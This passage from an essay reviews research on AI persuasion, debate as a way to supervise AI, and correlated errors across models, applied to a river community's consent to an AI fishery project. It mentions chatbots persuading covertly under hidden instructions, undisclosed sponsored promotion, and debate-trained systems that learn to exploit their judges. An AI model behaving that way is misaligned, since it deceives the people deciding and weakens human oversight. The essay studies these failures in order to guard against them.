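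In the donation experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. So when fishers say that the system seemed honest, the assembly learns very little about whether it was.

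### How long the effect lasts

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

Smaller studies of other attitudes differ on how long the effects last. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made people feel warmer towards political opponents, but most of the effect faded within a week. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that changes in people's moral leanings remained after two weeks, though one of the two kinds had weakened. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found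 that changes remained after about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

For the river, the date of the vote therefore matters. If people talk to the system on Friday and vote on Saturday, the effect will be almost at full strength when they vote. By the following spring, much of the enthusiasm may have faded, but the contract will still be in force. A month without the system before the vote would probably remove more than half of the effect, and it would also leave time for the internal discussion that the UN Working Group wants the people to control.

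### Which warnings work

Declaring a conflict of interest had mixed results in older experiments with human advisers. Newer experiments with chatbots suggest that the content of the warning matters a lot.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with the same persuasive chatbot. It shifted views by 12.6 points among people given no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying they were dealing with AI. Nearly everyone had realised this anyway. A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Their views shifted by only 6.3 points.

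*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants were given a short, general warning that someone can instruct a model to persuade, and that the model may select its facts. The warning reduced the shift in people's views by about 46%. Also telling people which way the particular model would argue made no detectable difference.

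Warnings had much less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which one book in five was sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. With a chatbot that promoted those books without disclosing the sponsorship, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four noticed any bias. In another group using the chatbot, people were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, but 55.5% still picked one, a drop small enough to be due to chance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people using a flattering chatbot, also found that labels lowered people's opinion of the system but had little effect on its influence.

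This may be because people in the political experiments mostly had a view to defend, whereas the readers wanted help finding a book. Both kinds of people will come to the assembly. A warning may do much more to protect the fisher who already dislikes the project than his neighbour who just wants someone to explain it.

### From one conversation to a people's decision

None of these experiments involved a community making a decision together. Their participants were mostly paid strangers in Britain or the United States, typing alone in English, usually about something that wouldn't change their lives. People on the river have known each other for decades, the subject is their food, and they will talk about it for weeks.

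Some of the findings probably still apply. Fishers will be much better than survey participants at spotting a wrong figure about trout, but there is no obvious reason why they should be better at spotting one about software. The persuasive effect of making many quick claims also seems fairly general, since it held for all ten policies and nearly every group of listeners in the 2026 experiments.

The effect of conversation among the people is much harder to predict. They could correct the system, for example if somebody's aunt remembers a drought that it described wrongly. They could also amplify its claims. If five neighbours repeat the same claim about fish stocks, it sounds as though five people have confirmed it, even though all five got it from the system. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this. When a second AI agent listening alongside the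 participant accepted the argument partway through, participants became noticeably more willing to accept it at that same point. A respected fisher who nods early in a public session could have the same effect.

There is also a gap in the evidence on repeated use. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations that the same people held with a model over four weeks, notes that existing studies often measure attitudes immediately after a single exposure. A family that consults the system every evening for a month might grow bored with it, or each conversation might renew an effect that would otherwise fade.

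### Company representatives persuade too

The company could fairly object that it has always sent people to make its case, and that nobody expected them to be neutral. The best reply is that the system works at a much larger scale. A representative who holds twelve half-hour conversations a day would need 167 working days to speak to all 2,000 people, while the system could speak to them all in one evening and repeat this the next.

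The reply that an AI can tailor its message to the individual is weaker than many people assume. Good salesmen also tailor their pitches, and in the 2025 experiments, information about the listener added only about 0.4 points to the effect. But that information covered only opinions and basic facts such as age and party. Nobody tested what a system could do if it knew about a family's debts or its quarrel over a fishing ground.

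If a human representative promises lenient limits to one family and strict ones to another, the families will find out when they meet. But a chatbot words every answer differently, so they can't easily tell whether it has contradicted itself or only rephrased its answer.

In some respects the representative is a greater danger than the system. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom the listener already knows and trusts, and the villagers know a company man who has lived among them for six years. They can also record everything the system says and limit the length of its answers, which they can't do with a representative who talks to them over drinks. The objection is therefore a good reason to hold the company's staff to the same rules as far as possible, but not to drop the rules for the system.

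### Rules for the sessions

The rules below apply when the system answers questions about itself or the project. People can still use a language model privately to understand documents that independent experts have approved.

| Rule | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system answers in public group sessions | Everyone hears the same answer, and those who know the river can challenge it | No direct test; conformity is a known risk |
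| It has no personal profiles and no record of who asked | The company can't target private weaknesses or learn who is wavering | Weak for persuasion; the rule rests mainly on freedom and privacy |
| The people fix the questions in advance | Experts can check the answers, and the company doesn't choose the subject | No direct test |
| The people keep and publish full transcripts | Others can find omissions and correct them | Indirect; Costello and colleagues found that corrections worked |
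| It makes no recommendation | The people do the weighing themselves | No direct test |
| Harms and refusal get at least as much space as benefits | True facts can mislead through selection | Indirect, from the research on paltering |
| Answers stay under 60 words, with a pause after each | People have time to think and object | Good; Hackenburg and colleagues tested a similar limit in 2026 |
| Someone first reads out the company's instructions to the system | People resist persuasion better when they know its purpose | Good for political views, poor for shopping |

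An assembly might not think of the two rules with the best evidence. In the experiment, the limit on length reduced the shift from about 14 points to about 10, which is still as much as a coached debating champion achieves, so it doesn't make the system harmless. But the limit has almost no downside, and interpreters would welcome it.

Public sessions need some protection against conformity. Everyone could write down or record their view before the session, and nobody should announce a position until it is over. People who dislike speaking in public could submit questions anonymously beforehand.

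The rule against recommendations has to cover hints. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) provides a useful model for the wording, with instructions that told an AI not to argue for or against the policy, not to praise or criticise anyone's position, and not to imply that one position was more reasonable. On the river, the instructions should also tell the system not to call a worried question "understandable" and a hopeful one "excellent". Someone should check the transcripts to see whether the model follows such instructions.

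If an independent expert finds eight serious harms and two benefits, giving harms and benefits ten minutes each would make the project look balanced when it isn't. The rule therefore sets a minimum for harms and doesn't guarantee benefits half the time. The community also needs separate questions about refusal, such as what would stay the same if people said no, and whether they could get the useful parts of the project another way, for instance by hiring two river wardens.

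If an AI system misleads people, transcripts let someone correct it afterwards. In a study by Costello and colleagues, participants talked with a model that argued for a conspiracy theory. A second conversation then corrected the model's false claims one by one, and belief in the theory fell below its level before the first conversation. Those corrections came immediately and dealt with falsehoods. It may be much harder to correct a misleading selection of true facts after a village has discussed it for three weeks.

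### Measuring understanding and support separately

The assembly can test whether its rules are working. It recruits 200 volunteers, with both the upper river and the river mouth well represented, and divides them by lot into two groups of 100. One group spends an evening with the system under the session rules. The other spends the same time with an interpreter, who presents an independent file and answers questions about it.

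Before going home and discussing the project with each other, everyone takes a quiz of 20 factual questions, ten about benefits and ten about harms. An independent expert writes the questions, and both the company and the project's known opponents may object to any that seem unfair. Everyone also rates their support for the project from 0 to 100. The results might look like this.

| | Independent file | System | Difference |
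|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about benefits, out of 10 | 7.0 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct answers about harms, out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.0 | −1.8 |
| Average support, 0 to 100 | 41 | 54 | +13 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the difference in support is 1.96 × 30 × √(2/100), or about 8 points, so a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Support rose while people's knowledge of the harms fell, which is a warning sign.

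The file group can help to show how much of the rise comes from what people learned. Suppose that within this group, each extra correct answer about benefits goes with 2 points more support, and each extra correct answer about harms with 3 points less. The differences in knowledge would then predict a rise of

2 × 0.6 + (−3) × (−1.8) = 1.2 + 5.4 = 6.6 points

Only 1.2 of the 13 points come from knowing more, and another 5.4 come from knowing less about harms. The quiz doesn't explain the remaining 6.4. They might come from the sheer number of claims or a friendly tone, but also from a sound argument that the quiz didn't cover. The calculation is rough, since people who score well may differ from the others in more than knowledge, but the experts can use it to decide what to look for in the transcripts.

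If the system group had instead scored 8 out of 10 on both halves, with the same 13-point rise in support, better information could well be the cause. If both groups had the same scores and support still rose by 13 points, the system would be persuading people without informing them. A fall in support with no gain in knowledge would be just as suspicious. The assembly should also ask whether the file is slanted. A third group that receives neither account would help to show whether the system or the file is changing people's views.

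A hundred people per group is enough to detect an effect as large as those in the experiments, but not a small one. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 280 people per group, more than a quarter of the community in each. Testing the same people again after a month could also help. If their quiz scores stay steady while the gap in support shrinks from 13 points to 5, much of the original gap was probably due to temporary persuasion. But the groups will have been talking to each other by then, which would also shrink the gap.

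Afterwards, both groups should receive both accounts and a list of what each account left out. If the warning pattern appears, the assembly should stop the sessions, publish the result and use the file to inform people until someone has found and removed the cause.

### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulation only when several conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must aim to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

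A system that tricked the people into signing away their fishing grounds might meet all these conditions. One that raised support by 13 points through a skilful choice of true facts probably would not, because it would be hard to prove that the technique was purposefully manipulative and that significant harm was likely. Such proof can be demanding. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, discusses several definitions, including one on which an AI system aims at an outcome only if it had other options, could recognise the outcome, predicted that its action would lead to it and stood to gain from it.

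The ban doesn't cover open persuasion. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but this kind of notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest that the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisers to name their sponsors, would be a better model, but those rules don't apply to chatbots.

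If the river is outside the EU, the Act may not apply to the project. The requirement of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) would still apply, and it has no threshold of significant harm.

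## Putting opposing AI advocates before the community

Session rules can make a persuasive system less overwhelming, but they don't reveal what it omits. If the system never mentions that permits cost a month's income from the second year on, somebody has to know the contract well enough to ask. A second AI system, instructed to argue against the project, might bring up such facts, because any unfavorable fact the company's system omits can strengthen the opposing case.

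The two systems would argue about particular claims, such as whether the fish counter works in muddy water. Neither would tell people how to vote, so the rule against recommendations could stay in force.

### Why two partisans may find more than one neutral adviser

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason why asking one neutral expert to look for arguments on both sides can work badly. Suppose an assembly can't see how hard the expert works and can only make her pay depend on what it decides. If she finds equally strong arguments for and against the project, they cancel out and the assembly's position doesn't change. The same would happen if she hadn't searched at all, so the assembly can't reward her for finding both. With two advocates, one can earn a bonus if the decision moves towards the project and the other if it moves away, so each has a reason to search.

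This result depends on how the people can pay their advocates. In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) extends the theory to contracts that reward the information itself, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts, especially when they argue opposite sides. On the river, a family that expects to lose its fishing ground would probably look for harms for little pay. An AI advocate earns no bonus and has only its instructions and training in place of an incentive, so the theory supports human advocates more directly than artificial ones.

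*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) assumes that the advisers know everything relevant and that the decision-maker knows their biases but can't check their statements. A single biased adviser withholds a good deal of information. Adding a second adviser biased in the same direction never helps, but adding one with the opposite bias always does. The published version (2001) adds that a longer debate with a chance to reply can bring out everything the advisers know.

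Extremists are an important exception, because they are of no value to the decision-maker in the 1999 version. An advocate who would say yes even if the river were dying conveys nothing by saying yes. The same is true of an opponent who would reject any project. The assembly should therefore let its opposing advocate concede points. It should also insist on evidence that people can check, which the model leaves out.

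### Debate as a way to supervise AI

AI safety researchers reached a similar idea while looking for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set it out in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In outline, it works like this:

1. Someone asks a question, and two AI systems defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements and can attack what the other has said.
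3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the more truthful and useful information.
4. In training, the winner gets a reward at the loser's expense, so both systems learn whatever wins debates.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to find one part that fails, so the judge has much less to check. Suppose the company's system claims that its limits would have protected the fish in all ten past seasons. The opponent points to the sixth season, for which the system used a count of 40,000 trout but the ministry's survey found 26,000. The judge can look up that one line in the survey instead of going through ten years of data.

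A mathematical argument also supports the proposal. A judge with limited time and one adviser can settle questions whose answers have a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle a much larger class of questions, called PSPACE. One example is who will win from a given position in a long game, where a written proof might have to cover every possible reply. In 2018 this was still theory, supported by one basic experiment with images, and nobody had yet tried it with human judges and ordinary language.

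The original argument also assumed that the honest debater had unrealistic computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that this debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. If each extra detail doubled the work, 50 details would multiply it by about a quadrillion. They designed new forms of debate in which the honest debater's work grows far more slowly.

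### Arguments too tangled to refute

Even a well-informed opponent may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example in which a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides its possible factors into a thousand ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. If the number isn't prime, at least one of these statements is false. A fast test can show the opponent that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The opponent therefore can't say which statement is wrong, and the debater who made them may not know either.

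A forecast of fish stocks built on 200 assumptions could pose the same difficulty. If it predicts that the trout population will double in a dry decade, an ecologist may be confident that it is wrong but unable to name the faulty assumption.

The proposed answer changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, still divides its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each step is right and doesn't have to pick out a false one. The prover then has to show that some estimates are mistaken, which it can't do if it can't locate its own error. For example, the estimator might give each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If errors in different steps were independent, the whole argument would have only a 37% chance of being right (0.99 to the power of 100). The mathematical guarantee also requires that the argument's conclusion not depend on tiny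 errors in the estimates.

An assembly won't weigh 200 probabilities, but it can apply the same principle by accepting a general objection, such as "I can't find the mistake, but seven of ten forecasts made this way turned out wrong."

### Why the fair comparison is a single adviser

Comparing judges who see a debate with judges who get no help shows whether debate adds anything to what judges already believe. Consultancy is harder for debate to beat. In consultancy, a single AI adviser, which may be arguing for a wrong answer, informs a judge who knows less than it does. The judge can question the adviser but has nobody else to ask. The assembly is in the same position when the company's system explains itself alone, so comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent would add.

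The comparison may flatter debate, however, because the consultant usually argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, chose this deliberately as a worst case. In their experiment, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those cases. Their overall accuracy of 74% then implies about 88% with honest consultants. Debate achieved 84%. If h is the share of cases in which a lone adviser argues for the right answer, the two methods are equally accurate when

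88h + 60(1 − h) = 84

The solution is h = 6/7, or about 86%. This is rough, since judges would presumably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right. But an assembly can't easily know that. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people learned to judge an AI adviser's reliability only when they found out the right answers after each round, and the people on the river will have to wait years to find out the right answers.

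### What happened when people judged

Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, had read the stories and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as exact quotations. Without help, judges would have been right about half the time. They answered more accurately after debates than after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

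This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 was so bad at defending wrong answers that, when it argued alone, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. This left an opponent little to expose. Today's models argue far better, so this result may be out of date.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise two experiments from 2024. Khan and colleagues had language models debate texts that the judges couldn't see. Human judges benefited substantially, and more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges. When these judges could see everything the debaters saw, they didn't consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. This suggests that debate works partly by revealing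 information the judges can't see, which is promising for the river case if the opponent has access to the company's records.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who already had opinions. Thirty-four held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 were sceptical, and they assessed factual claims with help from GPT-4o. The mainstream group did clearly better with debate than with a single adviser, called a consultant. Sceptics also did better with debate, but that difference could be due to chance. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, only 49% still gave the right answer at the end.

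Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people on scientific developments that few of the participants knew about. The judges read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, which took both sides in the debates.

| Experiment | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | from 61.4% to 60.0% | from 63.2% to 70.1% |
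| Carro and colleagues | from 51.3% to 48.8% | from 41.3% to 57.6% |

Where there are two figures, the first is the judges' accuracy before any help. In the last row, the debate group improved by 16 points, but from an unusually low start, and its final accuracy of 57.6% was not much better than a coin toss. This was nine points above the consultancy group's final accuracy, but with roughly 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 14 points, so it may be due to chance.

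*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. The researchers had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its case or using professional jargon. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong, even though an opponent was there to answer every time.

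Judges in this study were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories may explain part of this gap, because the true side always went first in two of them and second in the other two. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found an advantage for the second speaker in debates on subjective questions, so an assembly shouldn't assume that speaking order gives neither side an advantage.

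Experiments without human judges have also had mixed results. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, debate was about as effective as consultancy once the judges had suitable training. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The assembly has good reason to decline if the company offers a neutral AI judge to save time.

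### Where the experiments differ from the river

The experiments that measured accuracy used questions with known answers, so researchers could check the verdicts, but nobody can yet check a forecast about the fishery. A debate about the future may still expose a bad assumption or a missing test, but there is no evidence that the more convincing side will turn out to be right.

As in the persuasion experiments, the judges mostly decided alone about things that wouldn't affect them. Carro and colleagues had some people deliberate after the debate, in groups of two to four with a coordinator, but only for three to ten minutes.

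Much of the decision is also about values. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political or ethical questions, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a similar caution about value judgments and answers whose correctness is ambiguous. If the advocates disagree about whether the elders will lose authority, they can usefully debate how many decisions would pass from the elders to the system. But neither can be right about whether that loss would be worth accepting for a steadier income, so the moderator should stop them when they reach that question.

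### Two advocates built on one model

The company might also offer to supply the opponent by giving a second copy of its system different instructions. The results of Rahman and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues suggest that this has some value, since one model played both sides in their debates. But the copies may share blind spots and so overlook the same risks.

The copies may also argue one side better than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models are more persuasive when they defend a position they already held. If the company's model has learned to favour automated management, the copy arguing for refusal could make a weak case even if it tries to make a good one. People would hear both sides and reasonably think the company had won. It would be safer for them to choose a model from an unconnected developer.

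Even a good model needs information about the case to argue well. Carro and colleagues cite the finding of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. An opponent that has read only the brochure knows less about the fishery than most of its listeners. In the experiment with human debaters, 46% of the wrong verdicts involved an honest debater who failed to use important evidence despite having access to the whole story.

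The company also has more opportunity to rehearse. It could stage thousands of debates before simulated fishers and keep whichever wording wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that systems trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. The company should therefore disclose any rehearsals, and the opponent should get as much preparation time and computing power as the company's system.

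### When the evidence is one-sided

Equal time can mislead in a debate, as it can when the system presents harms and benefits. If nine surveys out of ten show that trout die above a certain water temperature, but both sides get equal time, people may think that experts are evenly divided. This false balance can favour either the company or its opponents.

The harm can be roughly estimated from Rahman and colleagues' figures. Among mainstream judges, 64.2% started with the right answer, and 8.6% of all judgments went from right to wrong after debate, which is about 13% of those that started right. About 43% of the wrong answers were corrected. Suppose people on the river changed their minds at the same rates, and 1,800 of the 2,000 already had the right answer about the temperature. After debate, about 241 of them would switch to a wrong answer and about 87 of the other 200 would switch to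 the right one, so the number who were right would fall from 1,800 to about 1,646.

With these rates, debate does more harm than good if more than about 76% of people are right to begin with. The real rates would probably be more favorable to debate where the evidence is overwhelming, because the wrong side would have less to say. Still, the assembly shouldn't stage a debate on every subject just because it has two advocates.

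Before the session, independent experts could list the claims that the evidence already settles. The moderator would read these out, with the evidence, and the advocates would argue only about the rest. Anyone could challenge a listed claim by producing a document, but not just by asserting the opposite. The opposing advocate's instructions should also allow it to say "I found no evidence of this harm." An advocate that must object to everything will eventually invent an objection, which will make its good objections less credible too.

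### A session for the fishery

The people choose the opposing advocate through their own institutions, and the families at the river mouth have a say because they may lose most. The company pays into a fund and can't withdraw the money or attach conditions to it. An independent technician sets up the model, and the people's lawyer drafts its instructions. The model must test the case for the project, quote its sources, concede points it can't answer and never invent a fact. Both advocates' instructions are read out at the start.

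A person could do the job instead, using the model to search the files. She might miss things, but people could ask her why she dropped an argument and get an answer from someone who has to live with the result.

Six weeks beforehand, both sides receive the same files, including the contract, the test results, the record of past errors and the ministry's surveys. The opponent's technician may also run the fishery system on cases she chooses. If the company withholds a file for commercial reasons, its advocate can't rely on it.

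The assembly picks four or five disputed claims and takes them one at a time. The advocates hand in their opening statements on each claim at the same time, so that neither can adapt to the other. Two rounds of replies follow, with the existing limit of 60 words per answer. To deal with the effect of speaking order, the assembly splits in half between two rooms, and the company's advocate goes first in one and second in the other. If the two halves reach very different views, the order may be the reason, and the claim needs another hearing.

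Every factual statement needs a page number or a record that a clerk can put up on the wall. A helper reads the passage aloud in the people's language, with the paragraphs before and after it, because an exact quotation can still mislead. This is slow, but it keeps people's attention on the evidence. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Careful readers may simply be more likely to mention evidence, so requiring a source for every statement might not produce the same gain.

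The community has chosen a fisheries scientist, who is on call throughout. She says whether a quotation supports the claim and names any trick she notices, but she doesn't declare a winner. Only 30% of the judges in the detective study correctly identified which side was using a trick, and those who did were less likely to favor that side.

Nobody may close a claim after only one round. A third of the wrong verdicts in the debates run by Michael and colleagues came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. If many people change their view in the last round, the moderator adds another round.

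### A dispute about the fish counter

Suppose one claim is that the system counts fish accurately enough to set fair limits. The company's advocate opens with the test report, which gives an average error of 8%. The opponent accepts the figure but quotes a footnote to show that all the tests took place in clear water. It then produces a maintenance log that records the counter missing 31% of the fish after heavy rain.

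In reply, the company's advocate quotes the manual, which says that the system adds 15% to its counts when the water is muddy. This is true, but the opponent uses an example to show that the adjustment is too small. If the fish in a stretch justify a limit of 10 tonnes, a counter that misses 31% of them would produce a limit of 6.9 tonnes. Adding 15% raises that to only about 7.9 tonnes.

The scientist confirms the arithmetic. The opponent has let people think the error would lead to overfishing, and she corrects this too. Counting too few fish makes the limit too strict, so the immediate harm would be to families' catches, not to the trout. Then an elder points out that the river is muddy for most of the month when people catch the fish they smoke for winter. Neither advocate had mentioned this, because it isn't in any file.

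The clerk records that both sides accept the 8% error in clear water, and that the correction for muddy water was too small in the one logged case. Nobody knows how often this happens, so the assembly asks for tests in the next rains. It also asks whether the contract could let the elders overrule a limit in that month, which may be the most useful result of the afternoon.

### After the advocates leave

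Both systems are then switched off, and the company's staff and the opponent's technicians leave. The scientist stays nearby in case the people want to call her back. The people probably lose little by keeping AI out of their discussion. When Carro and colleagues had people deliberate with two language models after a debate, accuracy rose only from 54% to 57%, a difference that could easily be chance.

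Before anyone speaks, each person privately records which side they believe on each factual claim and how sure they are. Carro and colleagues found the largest gains when they combined judges' separate verdicts by vote, especially when they gave more weight to more confident judges. That raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. The assembly can use the written answers to see where people disagree about the facts and which claims need more work.

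It shouldn't use the same method to decide on consent. Being very sure may be a sign that someone has the facts right, but it doesn't give him a larger share in the river. The short discussions in the experiment were also meant only to find a right answer. People on the river have to work out who would bear the losses and what they would owe each other if they accept, which may take many evenings.

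## Cross-checking with other AI models

Two advocates can both argue well and still overlook the same harm. To look for such gaps, the assembly can give models from several developers the same questions and documents, then study where their answers differ. This mainly helps find harms that the company's account leaves out. It is poorly suited to predicting how the company's system will treat permit requests, since other models' behaviour was not a useful predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's airline test.

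Cross-checking requires giving every model the same documents, because otherwise a difference in their answers may only show which model had the contract. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared AI judges with and without the source document. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5, the best judge without the document scored 0.587, while the worst judge with it scored 0.775.

### What two models may have in common

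Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) discusses an engineering standard that requires whoever checks a piece of software to be technically, managerially and financially independent of its developer. He notes that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model, or use models that learned from the same public text. He therefore treats independence as a property of a pair of models, measured by how often both fail on the same cases.

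| What two models may share | Example on the river | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The rival's system runs on a model from the same firm | Read both licences |
| Training text | Both learned about fisheries from the same English reports | Usually impossible to establish fully |
| Base model | A "local" model is an adapted copy of the company's | A technician checks its published origins |
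| Instructions and files | Both received the company's summary of the survey | Compare what each one received |
| Who pays | The company hires the firm that runs the second model | Read the agreement |

The people can control the last two rows and can usually get answers about the developer and the base model, but they can do little about the training text. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) notes that language models learn mostly from English and Western-centric sources, so models from three developers may all have almost no information about a people of 2,000.

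### Models that fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong options, they would do so a third of the time by chance. Across 71 models, pairs did so about 60% of the time. This tendency to make the same mistakes is called correlated error. It was stronger when both models came from the same company, and also when both were accurate but came from different companies.

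Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the power of 20). Every model could similarly overlook a family with an unusual claim to a fishing ground.

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so a fair measure of their similarity has to subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.81 + 0.01). If they actually match on 94%, the excess is 12 points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.67. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues,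 2025) refines this measure to account for whether the wrong answers are the same and how confident each model is. The paper applies it to 130 models, comparing each with similarly capable models from other developers, and finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An outside model that grades the fishery system's account may therefore approve errors it would have made itself. The study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and didn't establish why it grows.

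Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers 400 times. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r the correlation:

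n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

AI models can all agree and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the 29 may be debatable. But if the models' errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

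These studies used questions with fixed options, but the assembly wants to know what a model leaves out when nobody offers it options. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It gave five models from different developers sets of sensor readings. The models almost never missed a single reading above its limit, but all five consistently failed to give a warning when several readings were high at once and each stayed under its own limit. This is a small study by one researcher, and newer models may do better. Still, trout may die when a river is warm, low and short of oxygen on the same day, even if every gauge is within its limit.

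Models may also leave out the local details that make a hazard serious. In *SAFARI* (2026), a test of vehicle hazard analysis, they often identified the main malfunction but omitted the bend in the road or the slippery surface.

AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and found that their errors correlated at 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because the errors are measured against the same outcomes, so two cautious forecasters will both be far off when something surprising happens. But human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, so this probably doesn't explain all of the correlation between the models.

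A cross-check still has some value. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 AI-written versions of one program on a million test cases each. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, so the people's lawyer should look closely at any clause of the contract that several models misread.

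### Three models and one blind spot

If each of three models misses a real harm 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

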